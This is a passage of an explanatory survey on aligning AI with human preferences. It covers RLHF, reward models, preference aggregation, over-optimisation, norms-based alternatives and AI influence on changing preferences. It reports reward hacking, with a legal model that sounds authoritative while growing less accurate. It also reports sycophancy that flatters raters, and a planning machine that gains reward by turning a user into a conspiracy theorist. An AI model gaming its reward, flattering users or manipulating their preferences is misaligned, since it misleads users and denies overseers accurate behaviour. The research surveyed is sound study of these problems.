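Assistance games have made the most practical progress. The original methods worked only on very small problems, because the machine has to plan for everything it might learn. In 2025 Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues introduced AssistanceZero, which uses a neural network to predict a person's actions and rewards, then uses those predictions to plan ahead. They tested it in the building game Minecraft, where an assistant helped people build a structure without being told which of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible structures they had in mind. The assistant significantly reduced the number of actions people needed to finish building. A Minecraft house is a much easier target than a human preference, since the person knows what it should look like and anybody can check the result.

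Nobody has built a machine that runs on any of the four definitions, and all four still lack their most basic input, a correct account of how humans make decisions. *A research agenda for the final year* (2026) asks what that account is, and then which ideal AI should follow given that account. It raises the possibility that several kinds of norm lie behind people's decisions and that it would be wrong to reduce them all to ethics. Ku's program assumes a particular answer, because it looks for utility functions at every level of a person's thinking.

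Some researchers now suspect that machines can learn what they need without a formal definition. In *Dialogue* (2026), the AI researcher known as davidad argues that somewhere between GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 (late 2025), language models suddenly went from merely mirroring human values to grasping what it means to be good. Davidad had previously taken game-playing systems such as AlphaZero as strong evidence that a machine could become a brilliant strategist without becoming any more moral.

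If davidad is right, a machine may be able to use the concept of goodness without anyone writing out a theory of it. But a general idea of goodness would not determine whether Ana should live near her brother or her office, and a machine can understand a concept without acting on it. It is also hard to distinguish a model that has grasped what is good from one that has learned what people tend to praise. Both would answer most familiar questions the same way, so the best evidence would come from cases where most people turn out, on reflection, to have praised the wrong thing.

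## Do today's AI systems optimise human preferences, and should they?

Language models have learned a good deal about what people praise, partly because developers train them on it. The main method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which all the leading laboratories use, according to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026). A model that has already learned to write produces two answers to the same request, and a person picks the better one. Engineers use many such choices to fit a *reward model*, a program that can score any answer. They then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher.

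### From comparisons to rewards

Most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns the scores of two answers, r(A) and r(B), into the chance that a person prefers A:

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)).

Only the gap between the scores matters. If people choose A 75% of the time, the odds are 3 to 1, and the gap is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.10. This calculation assumes noisy rationality, as did the earlier one that inferred a preference of about one unit from Ana's walking on 73% of dry mornings.

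*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes what ideal training would then do with the scores. The new chance of each answer is proportional to its old chance multiplied by e^(k × r), where r is the answer's score and k is larger the further engineers let the model move from its original behaviour. Suppose the model used to give A and B equally often. With k = 1, it gives A 75% of the time, as often as people chose it. With k = 3, the odds become 27 to 1, and it gives A 96% of the time. Small errors in the scores can therefore have large effects on what the model does.

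So training optimises something that comes from human choices. But the reward model scores answers, whereas Russell wanted people to compare whole lives. The choices also usually come from hired raters rather than the person who will use the system.

### When the judges disagree

A reward model gives each answer one score, even if the people who compared the answers wanted different things. Suppose the judges fall into two groups:

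| Judges | Value of answer A | Value of answer B |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1 | 0.8 |
| 40% | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 0.60 | 0.88 |

If each judge picks the answer they value more, A wins 60% of the comparisons and gets a reward about 0.41 higher than B's. Yet B is much better on average, because the majority value it almost as much as A, while the minority get no value from A.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, give a more realistic case. A company trains a chatbot to advise school students on applying to college. Most of its customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps students from poor families. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less often. This is slightly more convenient for most students and very bad for those who can't otherwise afford college.

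More data would not reveal the mistake. Imagine that the 60% valued A at 1 and B at 0, while the 40% valued A at 0.8 and B at 1. A would still win 60% of the comparisons, but it would now be the better answer on average, by 0.92 to 0.40. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of the averages from such comparisons, however many are collected. In this model, numerical ratings would recover the averages, but only if everyone used the same scale. The experiments on anchoring suggest that even one person's scale may change from one day to the next.

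The reward model instead recovers a ranking by *Borda count*, named after an eighteenth-century voting rule. An answer's Borda count is the average share of people who prefer it to each of the other answers. For example, if we add a third answer, C, that is a slightly clumsier version of B, the majority will rank the answers A, B, C and the minority will rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Borda count |
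|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 0.6 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 0.7 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.2 |

B now gets the highest reward only because the data contain a worse copy of it, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. That happens to help here, but it is an odd reason for a model to change its behaviour. Language models often produce near-copies of the same answer, so the problem is likely to recur. Halpern and colleagues describe a repair that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours, but it requires somebody to decide what counts as close.

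The majority could also get their way by lying. If they claimed to prefer C to B, B's count would fall to 0.4, C's would rise to 0.5, and A would rank first again.

Comparisons can still be useful. Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that the reward model ranks answers correctly when people's disagreements are random in much the same way for every answer. The ranking can be wrong when some answers divide people far more than others.

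Siththaranjan and colleagues tested one such case with a public dataset from Anthropic in which raters had judged some pairs of answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. They then tested reward models on pairs of answers to "jailbreaks", which are requests designed to trick a chatbot into doing something harmful. A model trained only on the helpfulness data scored the harmful answer higher for 52% of these requests. One trained only on the harmlessness data did so for under 4%, but was no better than chance at recognising helpful answers. One trained on both sets, without a record of which was which, scored the harmful answer higher for 25%. The researchers then trained a model to predict a range of scores for each answer, where a wide range is a sign that raters were using different criteria. Judging answers by the bottom of their range reduced the 25% to 13%, while accuracy on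 helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%.

### How much can the average person lose?

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures the damage by dividing the best average utility any policy could achieve by the average utility a training method achieves. The worst case of this ratio is called the method's *distortion*. In the example with two answers, the ratio is 0.88/0.60, or about 1.5.

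In this model, utilities run from 0 to 1 and people choose noisily, with s measuring how sharply they distinguish better answers from worse ones. If each person supplies one comparison, then for every method there is some population in which its distortion is at least about s/2. With s = 5, people choose an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 more than 99% of the time, and the bound is about 2.5. Even the best method could then deliver only about 40% of the highest possible average utility for some population. The bound rises with s because sharper choices reveal less about how much better one answer is than another. A person who wavers between two answers shows that they are close in value, whereas a person who always picks the better one shows only which is better.

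RLHF did badly in this analysis because its distortion could grow exponentially with s when engineers keep the model close to its original behaviour, as they normally do. Nash learning, an alternative that doesn't use scores, came close to the best possible bound. It looks for a policy whose answers do as well as possible in comparisons against those of any rival policy.

Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, traced the exponential loss to a mismatch between the answers people compared and the answers the model would have given before RLHF. If the two match, RLHF does nearly as well as any method can, and if they don't, the loss is moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. This is a good defence of RLHF against rival methods, but it is less comforting for users, because in the worst case even the best method loses more than half of the achievable average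 utility. Averages can also hide a badly served minority, and *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) points out that the guarantee for Nash learning covers the whole population but not the groups within it.

Part of the remedy may be to ask each person for more than one comparison, because a single comparison per person cannot distinguish a population that doesn't care from one that is evenly split between strong preferences. According to Halpern and colleagues, two comparisons per person can make this distinction under fairly mild conditions, and response times also carry information about how strongly people feel.

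### Optimising an approximate reward

Even if all the judges agreed, the reward model would still be an approximation based on a limited number of choices, and training favours answers that score highly, including those the reward model overrates. Researchers call the result *over-optimisation*, where the score keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure gets worse.

Gao and colleagues studied this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They let one reward model, the "gold" model, play the part of the human judges. They trained a second one, the proxy, on the gold model's choices and optimised a language model against the proxy. The gold score rose at first and then fell. For reinforcement learning it followed the curve

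gold score = d × (a − b ln d),

where d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the trained model and the original, and a and b depend on the reward model. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, to take convenient numbers, the gold score reaches a peak of about 1.36 at d = 2.7. By d = 5 it is back below 1, and at d = 7.4 the whole improvement has gone. Penalising the language model for moving away from its original behaviour did not measurably improve the gold score at any given distance.

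Some newer methods train the language model directly on the comparisons, with no separate reward model, but they have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same curve to them, and found that correcting for people's preference for long answers did not solve the problem and might make it worse. More feedback does help. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) treats performance as limited by both the number of comparisons and the amount of optimisation. But engineers who keep retraining the reward model on fresh judgements gain less each time, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026).

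*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a severe case, in which a model was trained on legal questions with an imperfect reward. During training, its accuracy on 320 new questions fell by 43 percentage points. It got 141 questions wrong that it had previously got right, and corrected only 4 of its earlier mistakes. Meanwhile its answers came to sound much more like a lawyer's, growing by an average of 86 words and including more citations and far more legal jargon.

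Not every flawed reward leads to this. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward that is too high by the same amount for every answer. The answers are still ranked correctly, so choosing the highest-scoring one does no harm, however many there are. The harm depends on whether the errors favour the kind of answer that optimisation tends to find.

*Sycophancy*, telling people what they want to hear, may come from the judges' own errors. Researchers who analysed Anthropic's comparison data in 2024 found that agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses how training can strengthen such a bias and proposes a change that stops training from making a model agree with users more.

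The evidence against RLHF is more mixed than this suggests. Researchers often measure sycophancy by counting how many answers a model changes when the user disagrees. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), which examined 13 models from before and after this kind of training, argues that the count fails to separate how strongly the user's opinion influences the model from how firmly the model already held its answer. In these models, training changed how firmly they held their answers much more than how strongly the user's opinion influenced them.

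It is also debatable whether sycophancy fails to satisfy preferences. People who choose the flattering answer are getting what they want at that moment. To call their choice a mistake, a developer needs a normative assumption that isn't in the comparison data, for instance that people would rather hear the truth if they thought about it. That assumption may well be right.

### Adding written principles

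Developers now supply some of these assumptions in writing. In Anthropic's method, *Constitutional AI*, the model criticises its own answers using a list of principles, rewrites the answers and then learns from the improved versions. An AI judge can also use the principles to compare answers, which replaces some of the human raters. OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how its models should behave. These principles supplement comparisons. Even human raters normally work from written criteria such as helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness.

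A principle can override the raters' taste for flattery, which collecting more of the same comparisons could not do. But disagreement is still a problem. Halpern and colleagues note that a constitution is itself made by combining people's views, and somebody still has to decide what happens when two of its principles conflict.

Principles in plain language also leave a lot open to interpretation. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) imagine a student who asks a chatbot for the answers to a take-home exam. The chatbot has been instructed to be helpful. It could help the student pass by giving the answers, help the student learn by refusing, or explain the ideas without giving the answers. The instruction doesn't specify which of these is helpful, so the response depends on whatever the model learned in training.

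Developers train today's AI systems towards both the answers that raters chose and the answers that, according to a written document, raters ought to choose. Neither target is the user's own preference in the formal sense.

### What alignment researchers mean by values

Alignment researchers usually say they want AI to follow human values. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) looked at what this meant in 94 papers. They started from four influential papers, gathered 576 that cited them between 2016 and 2024, and kept those that dealt seriously with value alignment. At least two team members read each paper and answered a set of questions about it. The last column of the table shows how often the readers gave the same answer.

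| Finding | Share of papers | Agreement between readers |
|---|---|---|
| Treats values as measurable | 90% | 88.8% |
| Aims to maximise a utility function | 87% | 84.2% |
| Uses preferences in place of values | 82% | 85.5% |
| Does not define or describe values | 79% | 75.1% |
| Describes values only thinly, with no social context | 66% | 52.8% |
| Treats values as static | 53% | 51.0% |

The finding about preferences is fairly solid, but the one about static values is not, because two people answering a yes-or-no question by coin toss would agree half the time. Smart and colleagues put their overall agreement at around 85%, but the fifteen rates they list average about 70%. They acknowledge that the questions were subtle and hard to reduce to two options.

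The four original papers helped establish training on human feedback, so it is not surprising that most papers citing them rely on preferences. A sample that began with moral philosophy or AI law would probably look different. Still, these are the papers behind the methods that laboratories use, and if most of them never define what a value is, the methods rest on a definition that few people have defended.

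### Norms for a role

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) calls that answer *preferentism* and divides it into four claims: that people more or less act to satisfy their preferences, that rational agents maximise expected utility, that an AI system serving one person should satisfy that person's preferences, and that one serving many people should satisfy their preferences in aggregate. The paper rejects all four as general principles. Ana's diet and the dispute over incomplete preferences have already raised problems for the first two, so the last two matter more here.

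Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept the use of reward functions for small tasks. Someone buying groceries knows roughly how to trade quality against price, and a machine can learn that trade-off. But a rater who says that one answer follows an instruction better than another has only judged how good it is as an answer of that kind, which tells us very little about what would be good for the user's life. A machine that tried to optimise a person's preferences over many years would also have to deal with those preferences changing, partly under its own influence.

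They propose that an AI system should follow the norms appropriate to its role. For a general-purpose assistant, this means living up to the ideal of a good assistant, who doesn't pretend to be certain about what someone wants. Ana cannot rank her two job offers, so a good assistant would help her understand them and leave the decision to her. If she were furious with her brother and asked for help hurting him, the assistant might try to talk her out of it, and might refuse.

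Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that RLHF already works somewhat like this, and that researchers have misdescribed it. When raters mark an answer as harmful, they are applying a standard of harmfulness, and their choices are evidence about that standard. This changes what a developer should do about disagreement. If most raters fail to recognise an antisemitic trope, counting votes will teach the model that the trope is harmless. It would be better to give more weight to people who know what the trope means. If most users say they would enjoy a chatbot that copies published short stories, that might settle the matter for a developer who cared only about their enjoyment, but the writers of those stories could still have a fair claim to a veto.

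When a system affects many people, they want those people to negotiate its norms, which would differ from system to system. They doubt that anybody could run the alternative, a single machine that optimises everyone's combined preferences, because the calculation would be impossible and no company or government has much incentive to build an impartial machine. Agreeing on a few rules should be easier than agreeing on how to weigh every possible outcome for every person.

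Agreeing on norms may still be hard, even if it is easier, and people may be unable to agree on the norms that matter most. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that where an AI system hardly affects outsiders, its users can follow their own norms, and that elsewhere developers could use the norms people would agree on. But predicting a hypothetical agreement is hard for many of the same reasons as predicting what Ana would want after ideal reflection.

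The norms of a role are also not enough on their own. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that an assistant still has to learn what its user prefers. But their account doesn't require a complete ranking of everything, because a good assistant can ask, or hold back, where the ranking has gaps.

### Thick models of value

Edelman and colleagues want to keep more information about why people choose as they do. They borrow philosophy's distinction between thin and thick concepts, which Li (2026) explains with examples in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*. Thin concepts, such as "good" and "bad", evaluate something while hardly describing it, whereas thick concepts, such as "cruel" and "honest", do both. A preference ranking is thin. Two people who put their careers before their relationships have the same ranking, even if one is ambitious and the other is giving in to family pressure. A society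 that comes to reject slavery has changed its ranking, but nothing in the ranking shows that the change was for the better.

A *thick model of value* restricts what can count as a value. One version admits only considerations that are part of living well, which excludes "acquiring wealth" because it is a means to something else. Other versions require that people could justify the value to one another, or that it corrects an error or omission in the value it replaces. The restrictions are meant to exclude addictions, passing fashions and political slogans without specifying which values anyone should hold.

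The most developed example is moral graph elicitation. A language model interviews people about a difficult case, such as how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. It asks what they would pay attention to in choosing their words, such as whether the words are kind or supportive. The method treats these considerations as people's values, defined as "criteria, used in choice, which are not merely instrumental". Asking for a preference would instead produce a divisive ranking of outcomes, and asking for a principle might produce "pro-life" or "pro-choice".

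This method probably finds common ground that a vote would miss. But two people who both attend to kindness can still disagree about what to tell the girl, and the method may make that disagreement harder to see. Its restrictions aren't neutral either, since someone whose religious teaching is the whole of their answer might object to hearing that it is a slogan with a value hidden underneath. Edelman and colleagues describe the approach as still mostly theoretical, with few working implementations, so nobody knows how a model trained this way would hold up under heavy optimisation.

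### Do norms rest on preferences anyway?

A defender of preferences can reply that these norms are themselves a convenient summary of what people prefer. An assistant should be honest, and should let Ana choose her own job, presumably because people would, on reflection, rather live with assistants like that. And if a norm led to results that everyone would reject on reflection, we would change the norm.

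Zhi-Xuan and colleagues come close to granting this in places. They accept that a writer's veto over copying could be a policy that everyone would prefer once they understood its benefits and drawbacks. However, preferences can justify a norm without being what a machine should aim at. People want traffic lights because they want to avoid fatal crashes, but that doesn't mean a self-driving car at a red light should estimate whether driving on would better satisfy everyone's preferences. Its estimate might be wrong, and other drivers are relying on it to stop. Anyone who has seen what happens when a model optimises an approximate reward has good reason to want such rules, even if they believe that only preferences matter in the end.

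Edelman and colleagues argue that a theory that corrects preferences also depends on norms from outside them, because preferences cannot settle what counts as full information or as an improper influence. Carlsmith's doubts about idealisation support this argument.

When people's interests conflict, adding up preferences means that enough small gains must outweigh one person's serious loss. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues instead favour standards that nobody could reasonably reject, and the person facing the loss may have reasonable grounds to reject a standard that allows it. The weakness of this test is that people who disagree about a norm often disagree about what is reasonable too, and in practice the outcome may depend on who takes part. Li warns that asking communities to set the norms could worsen existing inequalities, because some communities are much better equipped than others to participate.

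Nesov could accept much of this. Formal preference, as Nesov described it, ranks an agent's possible policies, and the policy of being a good assistant might rank very high. The remaining disagreement is about machines that have no established role. Societies have worked out norms for secretaries, doctors and drivers, but not for a machine that could control nearly everything. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would rather have many limited systems than one such machine. If one system came to dominate anyway, its developers would still face Nesov's question about what to do with the world, and existing roles would help them little.

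## When a person's preferences change, which ones should an AI serve?

If a machine helped Ana for forty years, she would change her mind about many things in that time. Nesov wanted an answer that would hold forever, but Ana may give different answers at thirty and at seventy, and the machine may have caused some of the difference. Philosophers were arguing about what people owe to their past and future selves long before anyone thought of giving the problem to a machine.

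### Past and future selves

From the age of seven to twenty-four, the philosopher Derek Parfit most wanted to be a poet. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he explains that he knew other careers might tempt him, and that he wanted to be a poet even if he later stopped wanting it. He did stop, although he never came to think poetry less worthwhile. Did the old desire still give him any reason to write poems?

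Most people would say that a person can ignore desires they no longer have. Parfit points out that this is awkward for anyone who thinks a rational person should try to satisfy the desires of their whole life. If people can ignore their past desires, it is hard to explain why they must give full weight to their future ones. But counting past desires has strange results too. Suppose someone spends fifty years wanting to save Venice and paying into a fund for it, then loses interest with only a few years left to live. If desires count according to their strength and duration, the old desire may outweigh the person's current ones, and they should go on paying for something they will never care about again.

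Parfit treats desires differently when they rest on a judgement about what is worth wanting. In an example he borrows from Thomas Nagel, a young man values spontaneity, frequent risks and strong emotions, but expects to value security, status and wealth in twenty years. If the young man thinks those future values are worthless, he can't sensibly give them the same weight as his present ones. He may be wrong about them, since people sometimes grow wiser. But judgement can also get worse, and Parfit notes that many poets make worse and worse selections of their own work in successive editions.

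The young man expects to change no matter what he does, but other people have to decide whether to do something that will change them. The philosopher L. A. Paul uses the term *personally transformative experience* for an experience that changes what somebody values, such as becoming a parent. Someone who is fairly indifferent to raising a child may become devoted to it once the child arrives. They could therefore choose parenthood without much wanting it, knowing that they will want it once they are a parent.

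Richard Pettigrew, another philosopher, faced this problem when deciding whether to adopt a child. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), his post on the blog Open for Debate, summarises the answer from his book of the same name. He treats a person as a group of selves in which the present self decides for the rest. The value of an outcome is a weighted combination of how the past, present and future selves value it. Future selves get some weight because they live with the results. Past selves may deserve some too, if they made sacrifices that benefit the present self.

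Suppose Ana is considering adoption. At present she gives life as a parent a value of 3 and life without children a value of 6. If she adopts, she will come to give parenthood a value of 9, and if she doesn't, her values will stay the same. When her future self has a weight of w and her present self has the rest, adopting is worth

3(1 − w) + 9w = 3 + 6w,

and remaining childless is worth 6. She should therefore adopt if w is above one half. Now suppose that ten years ago she gave parenthood an 8 and childlessness a 4. With a weight of 0.2 for that past self and 0.4 for each of the others, adopting wins by 6.4 to 5.6.

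Pettigrew accepts that his argument doesn't determine the weights exactly, and in close cases like this one the weights decide the result. The method also assumes that a 9 from the future Ana means the same as a 9 from the present one. Nagel's young man could object that the method makes him count values he considers worthless. But the method explains why it can be reasonable to adopt a child before wanting one very much, and it stops the present self from ignoring the person's other selves.

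### When the machine causes the change

An AI system that benefits from a change in someone's preferences may have an incentive to cause it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) extends the usual mathematics of reinforcement learning to cover this possibility. The concern is practical because AI systems already measurably affect people's views.

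The usual model, a Markov decision process, has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how likely each action is to lead to each new state, and one reward function. The *dynamic-reward Markov decision process* adds a set of *cognitive states*. A person's cognitive state, θ, includes everything about them that affects how they judge the machine's actions, such as their preferences, beliefs and moods. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, R_θ. The rule for what happens next becomes

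T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a),

which is the probability that action a moves the world from state s to s′ and the person from θ to θ′.

Carroll and colleagues call such a process *normatively ambiguous* if no single policy is best according to every cognitive state the person could reach. In their example, a machine can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Showing him the theories makes him a conspiracy theorist, and leaving him alone returns him to his original outlook. Each version of Bob has an opinion about both actions:

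| Who is judging | Leave Bob alone | Show him conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob with his original outlook | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Before his preferences change, Bob never wants to see conspiracy theories, even if he were to become a conspiracy theorist. Once he has become one, he always wants to see them, even if he were to stop being one. No policy is best under both sets of preferences, so the process is normatively ambiguous.

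Scoring each action by Bob's view at the time leads the machine to change him, though the rule may seem fair. Over five steps, leaving him alone scores 5 × 10 = 50. Showing him conspiracy theories at every step scores −100 at first, by the original Bob's view, but +100 at each of the other four steps, by the view of the conspiracy theorist he has become, for a total of 300.

Over n steps, constant influence earns 100n − 200 and leaving him alone earns 10n, so influence earns more when n is at least 3. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a person who has two possible outlooks and can't return to the first after leaving it. If changing the person's outlook raises the long-run average reward, a machine that plans far enough ahead will change it.

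Making the machine plan only a step or two ahead would protect Bob, but it can cause other harm. Clickbait pleases readers at first and then leaves them disillusioned with everything they are shown, and short-term planning gives the machine no incentive to avoid it. Carroll and colleagues note that this problem was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer-term planning.

### Eight possible objectives

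Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding whose view should count. They test the rules on the cases of Bob and the clickbait, and on several others, including one adapted from Parfit. In that case, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he becomes a poet, he will hate it.

| Objective | Whose view scores each step | How it can fail |
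|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's view at that step | Turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist |
| Final reward | The person's view at the end | Does the same, even if there is only one step |
| Initial reward | The person's view at the start | Makes Derek a poet, and keeps Bob a conspiracy theorist if he starts as one |
| Natural shifts reward | The view the person would have had at that step without the machine | Makes Derek a poet |
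| Constrained real-time reward | The person's view at that step, but the machine may not alter how their views develop | Forbids helpful influence as well as harmful |
| Myopic reward | The person's view at that step, with no planning beyond it | Shows readers clickbait |
| Privileged reward | A single view that the designers consider correct | Somebody has to choose the view, and serving it may still change the person |
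| ParetoUD | All the views the person could come to hold | Often allows the machine to do nothing at all |

ParetoUD is short for Pareto efficiency and "unambiguous desirability". A policy is unambiguously desirable if it is at least as good as having the machine do nothing, according to every view the person could reach. Among the policies that pass, the machine chooses a Pareto-optimal one, counting each view as a separate person. This rules out converting Bob, because his original self rates that far below being left alone. A machine may still influence people under this rule, as long as none of their possible selves would object.

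Several of the objectives resemble methods already in use. A recommender system that learns from clicks is close to real-time reward, because users click on what they want at the time. RLHF is close to final reward, because raters judge an answer after reading it, so a model can score higher by flattering them or sounding confident. Learning a reward model once and then optimising it for a long time is close to initial reward. Retraining the model regularly may not help, because once Bob has become a conspiracy theorist, he will ask for more conspiracy theories. Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition is a form of privileged reward.

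In the five cases that Carroll and colleagues work through in full, only constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD avoid every outcome the researchers consider clearly bad, and both do so almost entirely by having the AI do nothing. It is not always obvious what doing nothing would mean, since a news feed, for example, has to show something. In the clickbait case, Carroll and colleagues counted showing ordinary news as doing nothing, which they admit was somewhat arbitrary.

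These cases show that each rule can fail even when the machine has complete information about what every version of the person wants. Because the cases are small and invented, they can't show how often each rule would fail in practice.

### The same numbers with a different story

Diana is lying on the couch, tired. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. While she is tired, she rates being left alone 10 and being nudged −100. After exercising, she feels energetic and rates being left alone −100 and being nudged 100. She then wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired and doesn't want it to.

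Diana's case has the same states, actions and rewards as Bob's, and only the story is different. Yet many people who think the machine should leave Bob alone would also think the trainer should nudge Diana. A rule that uses only the numbers has to treat the two cases alike. Pettigrew's weights don't distinguish them either. Over five steps, constant influence is worth −500 to the original self and 500 to the changed one, while inaction is worth 50 to both. Influence therefore scores higher than inaction for both Bob and Diana if the changed self has a weight above 0.55.

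Changing the numbers would not solve the problem. If the original Bob scored becoming a conspiracy theorist at −1,000 to show how bad he thinks it is, the conspiracy theorist could raise his own score to 2,000, and each could keep responding with a more extreme number. There is no agreed scale for comparing their scores. A better objection is that the model leaves out whatever makes Diana's case different, such as the fact that exercise is good for her and false beliefs are bad for Bob. Carroll and colleagues accept this, but doubt that designers could find and include everything relevant in a system that deals with millions of situations.

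The model also leaves out what people think about being influenced. Each reward function scores the machine's actions, and none directly scores a change in outlook. When relaxed, Diana might say she would like the trainer to nag her, however much she complains, while Bob would hardly ask a machine to make him a conspiracy theorist. Asking people in advance would therefore distinguish the two cases quite well.

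Advance permission doesn't always settle which preferences to serve, though. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. If the assistant obeys, it ignores the instruction she gave for this situation. If it refuses, it denies an adult the food she wants because of something she said months ago. An assistant that aimed at her future satisfaction might instead soothe her worries about her health until she ate badly without guilt. She would then be satisfied, but the Alice who gave the first instruction would be horrified.

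Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of changing selves. A friend of Alice's might remind her of what she said and then let her decide. That seems a sensible default for an assistant too, at least when the harm is small and she can still change her mind tomorrow. It is much less helpful for a machine whose every action affects what she will want, because the machine will have partly shaped the preferences behind her decision.

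### A fixed preference that allows for growth

Nesov's answer, from the emulation debate, was that a formal preference can stay fixed and still call for growth. A proof by Carroll and colleagues supports this. Suppose somebody has chosen a function U that scores entire histories, including every change in the person along the way. A single fixed reward function can then replace the changing ones if each state includes everything that has happened so far and the machine receives no reward until the end, when it receives U for the whole history. A policy is best in the new process exactly when it was best by U in the old one.

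A fixed standard of this kind can give different scores to two histories that end with the same Ana. For example, it could give a high score if she became religious after years of reading and conversation, and a low score if a machine produced the same beliefs by controlling what she saw. It could also leave some decisions to her. So Nesov was right that progress does not require the standard to change. But the theorem does not specify where U comes from, and Carroll and colleagues doubt that each person has a single correct U.

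Nesov's opponent in that debate found it hard to imagine choosing to become an agent with exact, unchanging preferences. Andreas answered that nobody was proposing this. The machine would have the fixed standard, and people could remain inconsistent if they preferred to develop that way. This is a good answer to the fear of becoming rigid, but it still assumes that a definite standard exists for the machine to follow.

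Parfit observes that if someone expects to grow wiser and can predict a particular change of mind, they have in effect already changed their mind. If Ana is confident that she will come to see her present view of her brother as unfair, she has a reason to drop it now. This helps Nesov, because a standard based on her present judgement can then include every improvement that she can foresee and recognise as one.

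Many people also welcome changes that they can't foresee, and it is less clear that they have a standing preference about these for an AI to consult. Pettigrew mentions research by the social psychologist Anat Bardi which suggests that people who emigrate come to share more of their new country's values. Suppose Ana would be equally glad to move to Portugal or Japan. She would become a somewhat different person in each, and might be pleased with the result either way. Saying only that she is open to change doesn't rank one future above the other. A machine that decided which job advertisements to show her would then be choosing her values, and her present preferences would give it no basis for the choice.

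Nesov could answer that her formal preference is for a process, such as choosing freely after visiting both countries, and for whatever outcome that process produces. That may be the best available answer. But the machine would then have to know which processes she would approve of, which raises Carlsmith's questions about idealisation again. She may have no opinion about some processes, such as the order in which an app shows her jobs, even if she has firm opinions about brainwashing.

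### Governing how preferences develop

Kanwal and Tran assume that AI systems can't avoid influencing what people want, and conclude that designers should decide how that influence may work. In *constructive alignment*, the machine is meant to improve a person's well-being while keeping its influence within limits. They call these limits *meta-preferences*, a term they take from Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, whose *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) called for a new field of "preference science" and distinguished permissible changes in preference from manipulation.

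They propose five limits:

- *Inner coherence*: the machine should not set a person's immediate wants, goals, commitments and values against one another.
- *Reflective endorsement*: the person should approve of what happened when they look back from the end.
- *Bounded influence*: the person's preferences should not move too far from where they would have been under some baseline policy.
- *Epistemic integrity*: factual errors that affect what the person wants should not get worse.
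- *Empowerment under uncertainty*: the less sure the machine is of what the person wants, the more it should keep their options open.

Bounded influence has the clearest mathematics. At each time t, the machine compares the person's expected preferences under its own policy with those expected under the baseline. The distance between them, Δ(t), must never exceed a maximum δ, and the sum of all the distances must not exceed a budget B.

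Suppose δ is 0.2 and B is 5. A recommender system is then not allowed to shift Ana's tastes by 0.5, even for a day. It may shift them by 0.1, but if the shift lasts and the system measures it weekly, the budget B runs out after fifty weeks. The rule therefore discourages lasting changes in particular, including good ones. Its effect depends heavily on the baseline used for comparison. Kanwal and Tran suggest that the baseline for a teaching system might be a human tutor rather than no teaching. They acknowledge that comparing with no intervention works badly for someone already caught in addiction or violence.

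Reflective endorsement does little to protect Bob, because once he is a conspiracy theorist, he looks back on his conversion with approval. Final reward has the same weakness, and so does the test that Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed for government "nudges", small changes in how choices are presented. Their test allows nudges that make people better off as judged by themselves. *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2022) discusses an objection from Paul and Sunstein that someone changed by a nudge may approve of it only because of the change. If a government nudged people into adopting children, most of the new parents might be grateful, but their gratitude would not show that the nudge was legitimate. Pettigrew looks for a replacement test that weighs a person's different selves, so that the later self is no longer the only judge.

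Epistemic integrity protects Bob much better. Conspiracy theories would give him false beliefs, whereas Diana's trainer needn't deceive her about anything. This is the proposal's best reason for treating them differently. But applying epistemic integrity requires someone to decide which beliefs are false, and Kanwal and Tran limit it to matters of fact. It would not stop a machine from making Ana more ambitious or less religious with carefully selected true stories.

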